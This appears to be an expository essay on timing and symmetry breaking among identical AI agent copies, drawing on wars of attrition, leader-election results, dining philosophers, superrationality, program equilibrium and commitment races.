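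If B reacts more slowly than A, B announces at a lower rate and A at a higher one. A therefore leads more often, even though it has more to lose by leading. A leader earns nothing until the other firm responds, and A would wait longer for B's response than B would for A's. B must therefore be less likely to go first, or A would always wait for it.

Differences in reaction time can have a large effect on who leads. If A takes one round to react, B takes three, and the copies' payoffs also arrive only after both have posted, A leads about 75% of the time. Two copies that share weights could easily differ in this way if one checks the log less often.

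When reaction times are equal, the more patient firm also leads more often. If A discounts half as fast as B, it leads two thirds of the time. Each firm concedes, by moving first, at the rate that keeps the other indifferent between conceding and waiting, so a firm's own impatience makes its rival concede faster. Kornhauser, Rubinstein and Wilson argued in 1987 for the equilibria in which one player concedes at once, rather than those in which the players concede at random times.

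Pastine and Pastine also find some support for random leadership in old studies of industries. The price of standard US cigarette brands changed eight times between 1923 and 1941. Reynolds led six of the changes and American led two. This record fits a contest in which one firm is more likely to lead but doesn't always lead. However, eight changes are too few to show that the firms were randomizing, and a change in either firm's costs could have produced the same record.

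### If the follower can respond instantly

In Pastine and Pastine's model, the follower always loses a little time. *On the timing of moves in two-player games* (Karp, Schmidt and colleagues, 2025) uses a different version of continuous time, in which a follower can see the leader's move and respond at the same moment on the clock. Following then causes no delay, so an impatient player no longer has to guess its rival's move to avoid one. Each of the two players chooses an action and a time, and can move at most once.

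*Electoral competition with endogenous leadership* (Schmidt, Karp and Streekstra, 2025) applies this framework to two candidates who choose when to announce their policies. Voters prefer the stronger candidate when the two platforms match, so the stronger one wants to copy and the weaker one wants to be different. If they have to announce at the same time, they can only randomize. If they can choose when to announce, either would rather wait a split second to see which policy the other randomly picked, so they never announce together.

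The stronger candidate leads in the only equilibrium. Running has a fixed cost, and an early announcement is worth more than a late one, so leading eventually stops being worthwhile for each candidate. In one numerical example, this happens a quarter of the way through the campaign for the weaker candidate and five sixths of the way through for the stronger one. Once the weaker candidate is no longer willing to lead, the stronger one gains nothing by delaying. As with the two fallbacks, the argument then extends backward to the start of the campaign, so she announces at once.

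This theorem requires that the two points differ, that the leader's payoff fall over the relevant period, and that the other player prefer following throughout. Other differences can change who moves first. *Timing Games*, Kováč and Schmidt's 2026 summary of their research project, reports that the stronger firm often leads in price competition too, but that a chance to keep a rival out of the market can reverse this. Neither result determines which of two identical copies moves first.

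Instant responses are a strong assumption for language model agents, which need time to read a message and generate a reply. The delay matters most when an agent can guess the other's choice, as in Pastine and Pastine's model.

### When waiting pays until a stock runs out

In the model by Stańczak and Struski, waiting earns the players money for as long as a limited stock lasts, whereas in the games described so far it only reduced their payoffs. Two shops with old stock each choose a date for raising the price, and the one that raises it later suffers a one-time penalty, such as the cost of orders it can't fill.

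The shops can't both choose fixed dates in equilibrium. If one shop plans to move before the other, it can earn more by moving slightly later while still going first. If both plan to move on the same day, either can avoid the risk of the penalty by moving just before. The shops therefore have to randomize, and the paper proves that there is exactly one symmetric equilibrium. In it, what a shop earns by waiting a little longer equals the chance that the other shop moves in that time, multiplied by the penalty.

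Suppose the shops can wait for at most ten weeks, the penalty always equals two weeks of normal profit on the old stock, and the new price only just covers the new cost. Then neither shop moves for the first 8.6 weeks, and each moves at a random time in the last 1.4. The chance that a shop still waiting will move at any given moment rises toward the deadline, whereas in the ordinary war of attrition it stays constant.

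The result depends on each shop choosing its date in secret at the start and sticking to it. Stańczak and Struski argue that this is realistic when firms have booked maintenance crews or scheduled promotions. If a shop can freely change its date, the equilibrium can fail. Once one shop has raised its price, the other has already incurred the penalty and may want to keep selling at the old price for longer than it planned. They also list an unused allocation of computing power for AI as a possible stock. But an agent can usually change its plans after reading a message, so the model fits best where a scheduler has fixed the times in advance.

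### When a player can't see that the other has moved

In every model so far, a player can see its rival's move, either immediately or after a short fixed delay. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study what happens when the delay is random. Two firms, with AI companies as the main example, are developing a technology that becomes more profitable as it advances but may cause a disaster that wipes out both firms' profits. Each firm would like to leave the stopping to the other. A firm that stops can't start again, but it keeps earning from what it has built. The risk ends only when both have stopped.

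If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, neither goes beyond a certain level of technology. At that level, further development isn't worth the risk even to a firm that expects its rival to stay where it is. A firm that stops there knows that its rival will see this and stop too.

This reasoning is weaker when news that a firm has stopped takes time to reach its rival. Until the rival finds out, it keeps developing, which takes profits from the firm that stopped and prolongs the risk of disaster. Each firm therefore prefers to stop second. In the paper's main numerical example, continued development leads to disaster after one unit of time on average. If the news takes more than 15 units on average to arrive, there is an equilibrium in which neither firm ever stops. With any shorter average delay, the firms eventually stop in every equilibrium.

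When a firm learns quickly that its rival has stopped, the same balance as in the ordinary war of attrition limits the extra development. A firm that holds out gains only what it can earn before the news reaches it, so a shorter delay reduces its gain but not the loss from both firms continuing. The firms therefore stop quickly, and on average they go past the safe level by an amount of the same order as the delay.

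Faster news can also do harm if a firm doubts that its rival is rational. Fudenberg and Koh add the possibility that the rival is a type that never stops. Two rational firms might still both stop at an agreed time, but a firm could carry on briefly to check that the other has really stopped, and it loses less by checking when news is faster. Faster news also makes stopping first more attractive, because a rational rival will follow sooner.

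In one example, each firm thinks there is about a one in twelve chance that its rival is rational. If the news takes more than about 2.3 units of time to arrive on average, there is an equilibrium in which rational firms stop together. If it takes less than about 0.56, stopping first can be worthwhile. If the average delay is between these values, no firm ever stops in any equilibrium.

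## What can make identical programs act differently

In the random equilibria of the waiting contests, each copy drew its own random time to move. Without separate draws, the copies need some other difference between them for one to lead and the other to follow. Computer scientists had worked this out for networks of identical processors by about 1980, and most of their solutions also work for copies of a model.

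### Why copies in step stay in step

A program is deterministic if its current state and input fix everything it does next. Suppose two copies of such a program start in the same state, receive the same inputs and run in step. The chapter *Leader Election* proves that processors on a ring stay in the same state forever, and the same reasoning applies to the two copies. If they begin a round in the same state, they send and receive the same messages and do the same computation, so they end the round in the same state.

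Two copies that both follow the rule "wait until the other has posted" will deadlock. In round 1 both read an empty log, so both wait. In round 2 the log is still empty and each copy's memory has changed in the same way, by one round of waiting, so both wait again. Every later round goes the same way, because nothing has made the copies differ.

Now suppose both follow the rule "post now". Both read an empty log in round 1 and post. Each finds the other's post in round 2, when it's too late to use, and gets the simultaneous payoff of 2.

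More elaborate rules do no better. Until there is a post, both copies see the same empty log, so under any deterministic rule they either both post in the same round or never post. Reasoning about the other copy doesn't help either, because if one copy concludes that its twin is waiting and that it should therefore post, its twin reaches the same conclusion at the same moment.

### Choosing a leader among nameless processors

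Angluin (1980), in *Local and Global Properties in Networks of Processors*, proved a general version of this result. Her processors have to choose a leader, so that exactly one becomes the leader and each knows whether it is the leader. Itai and Rodeh, in *Symmetry Breaking in Distributed Networks*, describe her result for a ring of processors. If the processors have no names, start in the same state and run the same deterministic program, no program can choose a leader in finite time on rings of every size.

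Her argument uses a ring of four processors. Each processor starts in the same state as the one opposite, and their neighbors match too, so opposite processors always receive the same messages. If one declares itself leader, the one opposite does so at the same moment. The program therefore either chooses two leaders or never finishes.

Real processors don't run exactly in step, and messages take varying times to arrive. Fokkink's *Leader Election for Anonymous Networks* shows that even so, no algorithm is certain to finish, because irregular delays may separate the processors but may also happen to keep them alike.

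Each remedy removes one of Angluin's assumptions. Labels give the processors names. Coin flips make the processors random instead of deterministic, but then no fixed time limit is certain to be enough to break the tie. Different histories start the processors in different states. The network can also be lopsided. In a star, only the hub is connected to all the others, so it can lead. An instance that starts several others and hands out their work is such a hub.

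### A fixed order on labels

The copies can avoid this problem if each has a different number and they all follow the rule that the lowest number goes first. Copy 1 posts in round 1, copy 2 reads the post, and they get 3 and 5 with no delay.

The rule requires the copies to know who is taking part. If copy 1 has crashed, copy 2 will wait forever for its post. The rule also gives copy 1 the worse role every time, although copies that meet repeatedly can take turns.

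### Private coin flips

Itai and Rodeh give an algorithm for processors that have no names but can each draw random numbers independently. It works in phases:

1. If *a* processors are still in contention, each becomes a candidate with probability 1/*a*.
2. Every processor counts the candidates.
3. A single candidate becomes the leader. If there are several, only they stay in contention. If there are none, everyone who was in contention tries again.

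With two processors, each becomes a candidate with probability one half, so a phase produces a leader half the time, and electing one takes two phases on average. Larger groups take only slightly longer, with the average approaching 2.44 phases as the group grows.

The algorithm finishes with probability 1, but no fixed number of phases is guaranteed to be enough. Two processors are still tied after ten phases about once in a thousand runs. This is rarely a problem in practice, but a designer who needs a guaranteed finishing time has to use labels or some other difference between the processors.

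The processors also have to know how many of them there are. Itai and Rodeh show that if the processors don't know this number to within a factor of two, no algorithm can find it and stop with a guaranteed limit on its chance of error. An instance that doesn't know how many peers are reading the log has the same problem.

Coin flips raise another problem when each copy wants to follow. Suppose the copies agree that whoever flips heads will lead if the other flips tails. A selfish copy would report tails every time, and if both did so, they would never settle who leads. Rock-paper-scissors avoids this because, if the loser has to lead and the other copy picks at random, no choice is better than any other.

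In the running example, if each attempt at rock-paper-scissors takes one round and the loser posts in the round after a decisive result, each copy expects about 3.43, compared with 2.88 in the waiting contest played in rounds. But the copies must reveal their choices at the same time, because on an ordinary log each would wait to see the other's, and the original problem would return.

### The dining philosophers

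Deadlock is a common problem when programs share resources. Dijkstra illustrates it in *Hierarchical Ordering of Sequential Processes* with five philosophers at a round table, with one fork between each pair of neighbors. Each philosopher needs both adjacent forks to eat. If all five get hungry at the same time and each picks up the left fork first, each then waits for the right fork, which a neighbor is holding, so none of them ever eats.

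*Common Concurrency Problems*, a textbook chapter by Arpaci-Dusseau and Arpaci-Dusseau (2019), lists four conditions for a deadlock over shared resources. Only one program can use a resource at a time, programs hold some resources while waiting for others, nothing can take a resource away from the program holding it, and the programs wait for each other in a circle. Removing any one of these conditions prevents the deadlock. Two copies waiting at an empty log are in the same kind of circle, although neither holds anything the other needs.

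The usual solution is to put the resources in a fixed order. The forks are numbered from 1 to 5, and every philosopher picks up the lower-numbered fork first. Four philosophers then reach first to the same side, and the one between forks 5 and 1 reaches first to the other. Anyone holding one fork and waiting for another is waiting for a higher number, so the numbers rise along any chain of waiting philosophers and the chain can't close into a circle.

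All five philosophers follow the same instruction here, and they don't need names because the forks are labeled. Numbering the philosophers also works. In *DPBench*, Hasan and BusiReddyGari (2026) gave the problem to language models, and a prompt that made the first fork depend on the philosopher's number cut one model's deadlock rate from 90% to zero.

Without labels of either kind, the philosophers need randomness. Lehmann and Rabin (1981), in *On the Advantages of Free Choice*, prove that identical deterministic philosophers who start in the same state, and have no central memory or scheduler, can't be sure of avoiding deadlock. This is true even if they take turns around the table, one small step each, because philosophers who are all in the same state before a round will all be in the same state after it.

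In Lehmann and Rabin's solution, a hungry philosopher flips a coin to choose the left or right fork, waits until that fork is free and picks it up. If the other fork is free, the philosopher takes it and eats. Otherwise the philosopher puts the first fork down and flips again. Deadlock has probability zero as long as everyone keeps getting turns, even if an adversary who knows every past flip decides whose turn it is.

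Avoiding deadlock guarantees only that somebody eats. Lehmann and Rabin show that an adversary could still starve all but one of the philosophers. Their improved version prevents this by making a philosopher leave a fork alone if the neighbor who shares it is hungry and has not eaten since the philosopher last did.

### Endless politeness

Two programs can also fail to make progress while both are busy. Oracle's Java tutorial gives the example of Alphonse and Gaston, who meet in a corridor. Alphonse steps to his left to let Gaston pass, and Gaston steps to his right, so they are still face to face. Both then step back the other way, and they keep blocking each other. Programmers call this livelock. It differs from deadlock, in which nobody acts, because everyone keeps responding to everyone else.

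Two programs can keep giving way to each other, which Dijkstra calls "After you"-"After you" blocking. In his example, the programs share a counter that starts at 0. Each program adds 1 to the counter and goes ahead if the result is 1. If the result is higher, it subtracts 1 and tries again. This stops two programs from going ahead at once, but each can keep adding its 1 before the other has subtracted. The counter then moves between 1 and 2 forever, and neither program goes ahead.

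Two instances that keep posting "you choose, I'll adapt" are stuck in the same way as two that wait silently. A monitor that looks only for silent agents would miss them, because they keep adding messages to the log.

### Back-off and timeouts

Random delays can end a livelock. A well-known example is Ethernet, the standard for wired local networks, which originally connected many machines to one shared cable. If two machines transmit at once, their signals collide. Both stop, and each waits a random number of short time slots before trying again. The range is 0 to 1 slots after the first collision, 0 to 3 after the second, 0 to 7 after the third, and so on up to a limit.

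Two machines therefore collide again with probability 1/2 on the first retry, 1/4 on the second and 1/8 on the third. The chance that all three retries fail is 1 in 64. Because the range doubles each time, the method works without a count of the machines competing for the cable.

Back-off fixes collisions but not deadlocks, since two copies that both wait never collide. It also works only for moves that the copies can undo. Two copies that claim the same task can both release it, but they can't recover an hour that each has spent building around a guess.

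A timeout, such as the rule "if the log is still empty after five rounds, post", prevents deadlock. But copies that start together and share the same timeout post at the same moment. In the running example, each then gets 1.18, less than the 2 it would have had if both had posted immediately. Among the philosophers, a shared timeout turns a deadlock into a livelock, because all five keep putting down their left forks and picking them up again at the same time.

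Copies started from one configuration file will usually share a timeout, so the designer has to make the timeouts differ. They can be random or depend on the copy's number. If copy 1 posts immediately, copy 2 after a minute of silence and copy 3 after two, the group keeps the benefits of a fixed order and can also cope with a crash.

### Letting the first arrival settle the roles

Copies of a model rarely run exactly in step, because servers take different amounts of time to answer them. This difference in timing can make the copies act differently if each posts whenever it finds the log empty, since the later copy may see the earlier one's post. If each waits for the other to post first, they deadlock however much their timing differs.

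If one copy checks the shared log while the other is still writing its post, it will find the log empty, and both will post. This is a race condition, meaning the outcome depends on the order in which programs happen to reach shared memory.

A lock makes that order reliable. Dijkstra describes a simple one in which a shared variable starts at 0 and each program starts with a 1. To go ahead, a program keeps swapping its value with the shared one until it gets the 0, and it swaps the 0 back when it has finished. The hardware carries out one swap at a time, so only one program can hold the 0. The programs are identical and deterministic, but this doesn't contradict Lehmann and Rabin's theorem, which assumes there is no central memory that every program can use. Anthropic's agent teams claim tasks using a file lock, which has the same effect.

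A lock can make copies act differently only if they try to claim it, and a selfish copy has no reason to rush for the leader's role. The designer could instead have the lock grant the right to go second, which both copies would try to claim at once. The winner waits and gets 5. The loser now knows that the other copy is waiting, so it does best to post immediately and get 3.

### What separates two instances of a model

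At a temperature above zero, separate random draws can make instances act differently, but the probabilities of their options are rarely equal. If a model posts with probability 95% when it sees an empty log, both copies post about 90% of the time, and exactly one posts less than 10% of the time. Yuan, Fang and colleagues (2026) prove in *Theory of Scene* that two copies drawing independently from the same probabilities over *K* options pick different ones at most 1 − 1/*K* of the time. With two roles, that limit is one half, and the copies reach it only if they pick each role with equal probability. Instances that can run code could call a random number generator instead of relying on their own sampling.

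A random number generator can make copies act differently only if each copy starts it from a different seed. If two instances each write a script with the seed set to 42, they get the same "random" number. Copies that have labels could still use a shared number to make a fixed order fair, for example by agreeing that copy 1 leads if the number is odd and copy 2 leads if it is even.

A label has no effect unless some rule uses it. In one of Yuan and colleagues' tests, two copies at temperature zero had to pick different objects. Naming one Leader and the other Follower didn't help, because the names didn't determine which object each copy should take. Copies can sometimes supply the rule themselves. In a few trial runs in *LoopBench* (Parsaee, Talebirad and colleagues, 2025), an instance of GPT-5.1 proposed that in a persistent conflict the agent with the smallest ID should be the one to change.

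Different histories can serve in place of labels, and instances that have been running for a while nearly always have them. A difference can settle the roles if both copies know about it. If only one does, the difference acts like a coin flip and can't guarantee that exactly one copy will post. In the running example, one instance might be building the half of the program that writes the data while the other builds the half that reads it. If both know this, a single line in their shared prompt, "whoever writes the data chooses the format", is enough.

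## How copies that expect to choose alike should time their moves

So far, each copy has tried to predict the other's behavior and respond to it. Copies that know they are copies can instead judge each option by what would happen if both chose it.

Philosophers disagree about whether a copy should choose as if its twin will choose the same way. Under causal decision theory, an agent considers only what its choice will cause. One copy's choice doesn't cause the other's, so each should treat the other's choice as fixed, even if it doesn't know what that choice is. Under evidential decision theory, an agent also treats its own choice as evidence. If a copy decides to wait, it has good reason to think that its twin, with the same weights and prompt, is deciding to wait too. Under functional decision theory, which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares proposed, an agent treats the two choices as results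 of one computation, so the output of that computation determines both.

### Copies that can't act differently

Suppose two deterministic copies run in step, with the running example's payoffs of F = 5, L = 3 and M = 2 and a discount factor of 0.9 per round. A copy that reasons causally first guesses how likely the other is to post. If it puts the chance above about 12% per round, it expects to do better by waiting. But the other copy makes the same guess and waits too, so the log stays empty.

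An evidential reasoner can rule out posting second, because deterministic copies in step either post in the same round or never post. Each copy gets 2 if they post in round 1, 1.8 if they post in round 2, and 0 if they never post, so both should post in round 1. Functional decision theory leads to the same answer.

The copies should wait only if they expect a better result from waiting than from moving now. For example, if the user would soon step in and choose a format worth 2.5 to each copy, both should leave the choice to the user.

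### Twenty thinkers and one telegram

Copies that can make separate random draws have better options. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter worked out a simple case, which he called the Platonia dilemma, in a 1983 magazine column reprinted in *Metamagical Themas* (Hofstadter, 1985). An oil trillionaire writes to 20 leading rational thinkers, any of whom may claim a billion dollars by telegram within 48 hours. The money is paid only if exactly one telegram arrives, and it goes to the sender. The thinkers may not contact each other or share the prize.

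If all 20 reason their way to the same definite answer, nobody wins, whether the answer is to send a telegram or not to. Hofstadter's solution is for each thinker to roll a die and send a telegram with probability p. With N thinkers, the chance that exactly one telegram arrives is

Np(1 − p)^(N−1)

because any of the N could be the sender while the other N − 1 hold back. The derivative with respect to p is N(1 − p)^(N−2)(1 − Np), which is zero at p = 1/N.

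Each of the 20 should therefore send a telegram with probability 1/20. Exactly one telegram arrives with probability (19/20)^19, or about 0.38, so each thinker has just under a 2% chance of winning. None arrives about 36% of the time, and two or more arrive about 26% of the time. Adding more thinkers barely lowers the chance that exactly one arrives, which never falls below 1/e, or about 0.37. Itai and Rodeh's nameless processors use the same 1/N rule to choose a leader, but they can try again after a failure.

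Hofstadter says that a thinker who would send a telegram even after the die comes up "don't send" never really decided to follow the die. The thinker seems to have nothing to lose by sending it, but if that argument persuades one of 20 like-minded thinkers, it should persuade all of them, and 20 telegrams will arrive.

Hofstadter's solution assumes that everyone who reasons well will reach the same answer. He compares the thinkers to two schoolchildren in different counties who each divide 507 by 13. Neither influences the other, yet both get 39. If one of them first gets 49 and then finds the mistake, she also changes her mind about what the other child wrote. Hofstadter calls people superrational if they reason this way and count on each other to do so.

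Douglas Hofstadter asked 20 friends to each play a single round of the prisoner's dilemma against all the others at once, with real money, and 14 defected. People have good reason to doubt that others think as they do, but two instances of a model with the same weights and prompt have much less.

### The best shared policy

Two copies at an empty log can also try again, which the thinkers can't. If neither posts in one round, they face the same problem in the next, with a prize a tenth smaller. The best shared policy is the one that gives each copy the highest expected payoff when both follow it. Because only the size of the prize changes, the copies can use the same posting probability p in every round.

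Let V be what the policy is worth to each copy. Both post with probability p², and each gets M. A copy leads with probability p(1 − p) and follows with the same probability. With probability (1 − p)² both wait, which leaves each with δV. Solving for V gives

V = [p²M + p(1 − p)(L + F)] / [1 − δ(1 − p)²]

With the numbers from the running example, V is (8p − 6p²) / (0.1 + 1.8p − 0.9p²). Setting the derivative to zero gives 9p² + 3p − 2 = 0, so p = 1/3 and V = 10/3, or about 3.33.

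| | Symmetric equilibrium | Best shared policy |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that each copy posts in a round | 12% | 33% |
| Average rounds of waiting | 3.4 | 0.8 |
| Chance that the contest ends in a collision | 6% | 20% |
| Expected payoff to each copy | 2.88 | 3.33 |

The copies accept more collisions in exchange for much less waiting. They gain even more if they can check the log more often. With ten checks in the time of one round, the best shared policy gives each copy 3.74 out of a possible 4, compared with 2.98 at the equilibrium.

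A causal reasoner wouldn't stick to this policy. If it assumes the other copy posts with probability 1/3, posting gives it 2.67 on average. Waiting one round gives it 5 a third of the time and otherwise leaves it with 0.9 × 3.33 = 3, for an average of 3.67. Waiting until the other copy posts gives it even more, an average of 4.17. But the other copy reasons the same way, and as both post less often, waiting becomes less attractive. In the symmetric equilibrium, each posts only 12% of the time, and waiting is no better than posting. Because they try to take advantage of each other, each copy gets about 0.45 less than if both had kept to the policy.

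An evidential reasoner is also tempted to depart from the policy, though less strongly. Suppose a copy's random draw comes up "post", and posting is worth 2.67. The copy might prefer that both copies ignore such draws for one round and then return to the policy, which would be worth 3. But it will have the same reason to ignore the draw in every later round, and if both copies always do so, neither ever posts.

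The copies therefore have to treat the draw as binding. Hofstadter suggests a button that rolls a die and sends the telegram or withholds it, with no chance to back out. Instances that can run code could get the same effect with a script that draws a number and posts automatically.

None of this matters if the copies care only about their combined payoff. Emmons and colleagues prove that when players share one payoff, the best symmetric policy is also a Nash equilibrium. In the running example, if one copy posts with probability 1/3, the expected total is 6.67 whether the other posts now or waits a round. Neither copy can gain by departing from the policy, so even a causal reasoner can follow it.

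Emmons and colleagues also show that when such a policy involves randomness, small differences between the players can raise the total. Here the total rises if one copy posts slightly more often and the other slightly less. Two copies that share a goal but build up different histories could therefore do better than the best shared policy, but only if their posting rates shift in opposite directions.

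### A prisoner's dilemma with an option to wait

In Hofstadter's version of the prisoner's dilemma, two cooperators get 3 each, two defectors get 1 each, and a lone defector gets 5 while the cooperator gets 0. Copies that choose alike gain nothing by randomizing in this game. If each independently cooperates with probability p, each expects a payoff of 1 + 3p − p², which is highest at p = 1, when both always cooperate.

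Suppose each copy can either commit to a move immediately or wait to read the other's move. The value of moving second depends on what the second copy does after reading the first copy's move.

| What the second copy does | Best first move | First copy gets | Second copy gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defects whatever it reads | Defect | 1 | 1 |
| Repeats the first move | Cooperate | 3 | 3 |

A causal reasoner that moves second will defect, because defecting earns it 5 instead of 3 if the first copy cooperated, and 1 instead of 0 if the first copy defected. The first copy can predict this, so it defects too. Moving second would earn 5 only if the first copy cooperated by mistake, and a copy that wouldn't make that mistake shouldn't expect the other copy to make it.

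If the second copy repeats the first move, the first copy does best to cooperate, and both get 3. Each gets the same payoff whoever goes first, so any loss from delay is a reason to post at once. However, after reading that the first copy cooperated, the second has to give up the 5 it could get by defecting. Philosophers treat this choice as a form of Newcomb's problem.

If the copies would cooperate when moving at the same time, M is 3. Moving second is worth at most 3 under either rule, so neither copy gains by waiting.

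Waiting can even remove their reason to cooperate. Hofstadter argues that a player should cooperate even if the others' answers are already in sealed envelopes, since the player's own reasoning is evidence of what the envelopes contain. A copy that waits and reads the other's move has opened the envelope, so its own choice tells it nothing new about the other's, and the evidential argument for cooperating no longer applies. If both copies know this, whichever moves first will defect, and each ends up with 1 instead of 3. The option to wait can therefore leave both worse off, even though it looks like protection against cooperating alone. In this game, copies that expect to choose alike should cooperate at once, without looking at each other's move.

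### Programs that run each other

A program can also run the other program to try to find out its move before either has moved. Computer scientists study this in program games, where each player submits a program that can read the other's source code before choosing an action. Caspar Oesterheld explains the idea in a podcast interview, *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium* (Filan, 2026). In his version of the prisoner's dilemma, each player can take 1 or give the other 3.

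The simplest cooperative program cooperates if the other's code is identical to its own and defects otherwise, so a single extra space in one of the programs makes both defect. A less fragile program runs the other program and does whatever it does. This works if only one player submits such a program. If both do, the first runs the second, which runs the first, and so on forever. This is the same deadlock as at the empty log, except that it happens inside the computation and neither program ever produces a move.

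Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, fixes this with a small probability ε:

1. With probability ε, cooperate without looking.
2. Otherwise, run the other program with this program as its opponent.
3. Do whatever the other program did in that run.

When two such programs meet, each level of simulation has a chance ε of being the last. The innermost program cooperates, and every program above it copies that choice. The average number of simulations is (1 − ε)/ε, or 99 when ε = 0.01. The risk of being exploited is also small, since a program that always defects against this one gets only 1.03 on average, while cooperating would get it 3.

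The ε here resembles the posting probability p, since in both cases the players get unstuck only because each sometimes acts without seeing what the other does. If both act without looking, the result is harmless in the prisoner's dilemma, because both cooperate, but at the message log it is a collision.

Two copies also can't use simulation to decide which of them should post. Suppose each posts with probability ε and otherwise simulates its twin and does the opposite. Whether a copy posts then depends on whether the number of simulations is even or odd, which is close to a coin flip. With separate random draws, the copies act differently about half the time, no better than if they had flipped coins.

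Other programs look for proofs instead of running simulations. One program in *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022) cooperates if it can prove that its own cooperation implies the other's. Against an exact copy, the proof is trivial because both halves of the statement are the same. This method is close to a formal version of reasoning that one's own choice settles a copy's choice. It needs neither waiting nor randomness, and it also works against Oesterheld's ε program. But *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2025) points out that proving anything about what a large neural network will do may be impossible.

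They also extend simulation to three or more players. If each of three programs runs both of the others, each simulation leads to almost two more on average, and the process may never end. To prevent this, they give the programs a shared list of random numbers. Each program counts the numbers before the first one below ε, and that count determines its step in an imaginary repeated game. It then runs all the programs at earlier steps by giving them the list with some of the first numbers removed. A program on the first step acts without running any others, so the process is certain to end.

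The programs can still take an extremely long time to finish. With three programs, a count of ten leads to about a million program runs, because each extra step multiplies the number of runs by four. Cooper and colleagues note that for small ε the expected running time is infinite, even though the programs finish with probability 1.

### The race to commit first

Some agents have a reason to hurry instead. In *The Commitment Races problem*, Kokotajlo describes agents that each want to commit before the other does. In the game of chicken, two drivers head toward each other and the one who swerves loses. A driver who visibly throws out the steering wheel wins, because the other then has to swerve. If both throw out their steering wheels at the same time, they crash.

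The running example contains a race of this kind. Each copy would rather post its format second, which can give it a reason to be the first to make a binding announcement that it will never post first. The other copy would then do best to post at once and take 3. If each copy makes this commitment before reading the other's, they are deadlocked for good.

An agent can move first without acting earlier by the clock. Kokotajlo considers agents that learn about each other by thinking, each at its own pace, and that give way to any commitment they have learned about by the time they choose. Such an agent could lose the race to commit before anyone has sent a message.

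abramdemski (2018), in *In Logical Time, All Games are Iterated Games*, uses the informal term "logical time" for an order based on which reasoning depends on which. A chess player who imagines a losing line of play and rejects it is later in logical time than the imagined game. Agents that try to predict each other are competing to be later, although in chicken it can be better to be earlier. Exact copies can't win either way, because they do the same thinking in the same order. Two instances with different limits on how long they can think might not be tied, but the one that thinks longer would have an advantage only in some games.

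The race rewards agents for committing before they have thought enough. In one of Kokotajlo's examples, two AI systems each decide early to punish anyone who bullies them. Their ideas of a fair share differ slightly, so each sees the other's demands as bullying, and they end up at war.

Eliezer Yudkowsky objects that only foolish agents give in to whoever commits first. Suppose two agents have to split $10, and one demands $6 when the other thinks $5 each is fair. The second agent can accept with a probability slightly below 5/6. The demand then earns less than $5 on average, so committing to it early gains nothing.

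The same method works at the message log. Suppose one copy has committed to waiting forever, and the other thinks an equal split of 4 each would be fair. The second copy can post with a probability just under 4/5 and otherwise never post, so that the committed copy gets less than 4 on average. But this also lowers the second copy's own average to about 2.4, from the 3 it would get by giving in.

One reply to Yudkowsky is that agents may disagree about what is fair. If each thinks it deserves $6, each will sometimes refuse the other's demand and has a reason to commit early to its own idea of fairness. This is a serious problem for strangers but not for exact copies, which have the same idea of fairness. Another reply, which worries me more for copies, is that the AI systems people actually build may not reason so carefully, and if one copy commits hastily, its twin probably does too.

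Exact copies wouldn't be safer if each committed before thinking about the other, since each could infer the other's commitment from its own. *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025) originally relied on agents committing in this way, but within days its author found a potentially fatal flaw. The author kept a narrower claim, that the proposed solution could stop a small overlap between two sides' commitments from turning into a disaster.

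### Copies that are only similar

Most instances that meet will differ in some way. Suppose a deterministic copy thinks the other will follow the same plan with probability b, and the opposite plan otherwise. If the two plans are to post now or to wait forever, posting is worth 2b + 3(1 − b) and waiting is worth 5(1 − b), so posting is better whenever b exceeds 1/2.

But the copy could wait just one round and then post if the log is still empty. Against a twin with the same plan, this leads to a collision in round 2, worth 1.8. Against one that posts at once, it earns 5. Posting at once beats this plan only if b is above 10/11, or about 91%, whereas it beats waiting forever even when there is a lot of doubt about how similar the copies are.

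Kundu and colleagues develop a general theory for players that are similar to some degree. In their equilibrium, each player assumes that if it changes its strategy, the other will make the same change with probability b and otherwise keep its current strategy. This is a Nash equilibrium when b = 0 and the best shared policy when b = 1.

Their condition is easy to apply to the two-period game with free waiting. If a copy posts early with probability p and the other with probability q, its payoff is 2 + p + 3q − 4pq. When the two probabilities are equal, a small increase in p changes the payoff at a rate of 1 − 4p, and a small increase in q changes it at a rate of 3 − 4p. Counting the second effect with weight b and setting the sum to zero gives

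p = (1 + 3b) / (4 + 4b)

As b rises from 0 to 1, the posting probability rises from 1/4 to 1/2 and each copy's payoff from 2.75 to 3. At b = 0.5 the payoff is 2.97, so copies that are half alike get almost nine tenths of the increase.

Larger groups have to be more alike to get the same guarantee. Kundu and colleagues prove that in any such equilibrium, a player's payoff falls short of what the best shared policy would give it by at most 1 − b^(n−1) times the range of its possible payoffs, where b is the similarity between players and n is the number of players. At 95% similarity, the limit is 5% of the range for two copies but 37% for ten.

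In the prisoner's dilemma, whether a copy should cooperate depends on b, the probability that the other player chooses alike, and on what that player does otherwise. With Hofstadter's payoffs, cooperating is better if b is above 1/3 when the other player would otherwise defect, or above 5/7 when it would otherwise do the opposite of what the copy does. Kundu and colleagues read the reasoning of language models that had been given a similarity score and found that the models usually assumed the other player would otherwise defect, but a few assumed it would do the opposite.

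The models also differed in whether similarity affected their choices. Six of the nine always defected at 0% similarity and always cooperated at 100%, reaching full cooperation at scores between 60% and 80%. GPT-5.4 mini defected even at 100%, and its reasoning tended to treat the other player as a separate decision-maker, as a causal reasoner would. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated most often at 80% and not at all at 100%. Each result comes from only ten samples, and stronger models are now available. Kundu and colleagues also cite an Anthropic evaluation in which more capable models tended to be more favorable to evidential decision theory.

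An accurate similarity score can be enough for agents to cooperate. *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2022) proves that agents that see only a single number for their similarity can reach the same cooperative outcomes as agents that can read each other's code. But when Kundu and colleagues tested five models with a score that supposedly came from comparing random die rolls or coin tosses, only two recognized it as noise, and even those two sometimes cooperated when the score reached 100%.

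Small doubts can also grow. Hofstadter describes a game in which 20 people each have a button. Anyone who pushes gets $100. If nobody pushes, everyone gets $1,000, but if anyone does, those who held back get nothing. Pushing pays more on average once each of the others has more than about an 11% chance of pushing. A player with even a slight doubt about holding back will realize that the others probably have it too, which is a reason to doubt more. Hofstadter calls this "reverberant doubt", and players who notice it faster push sooner.

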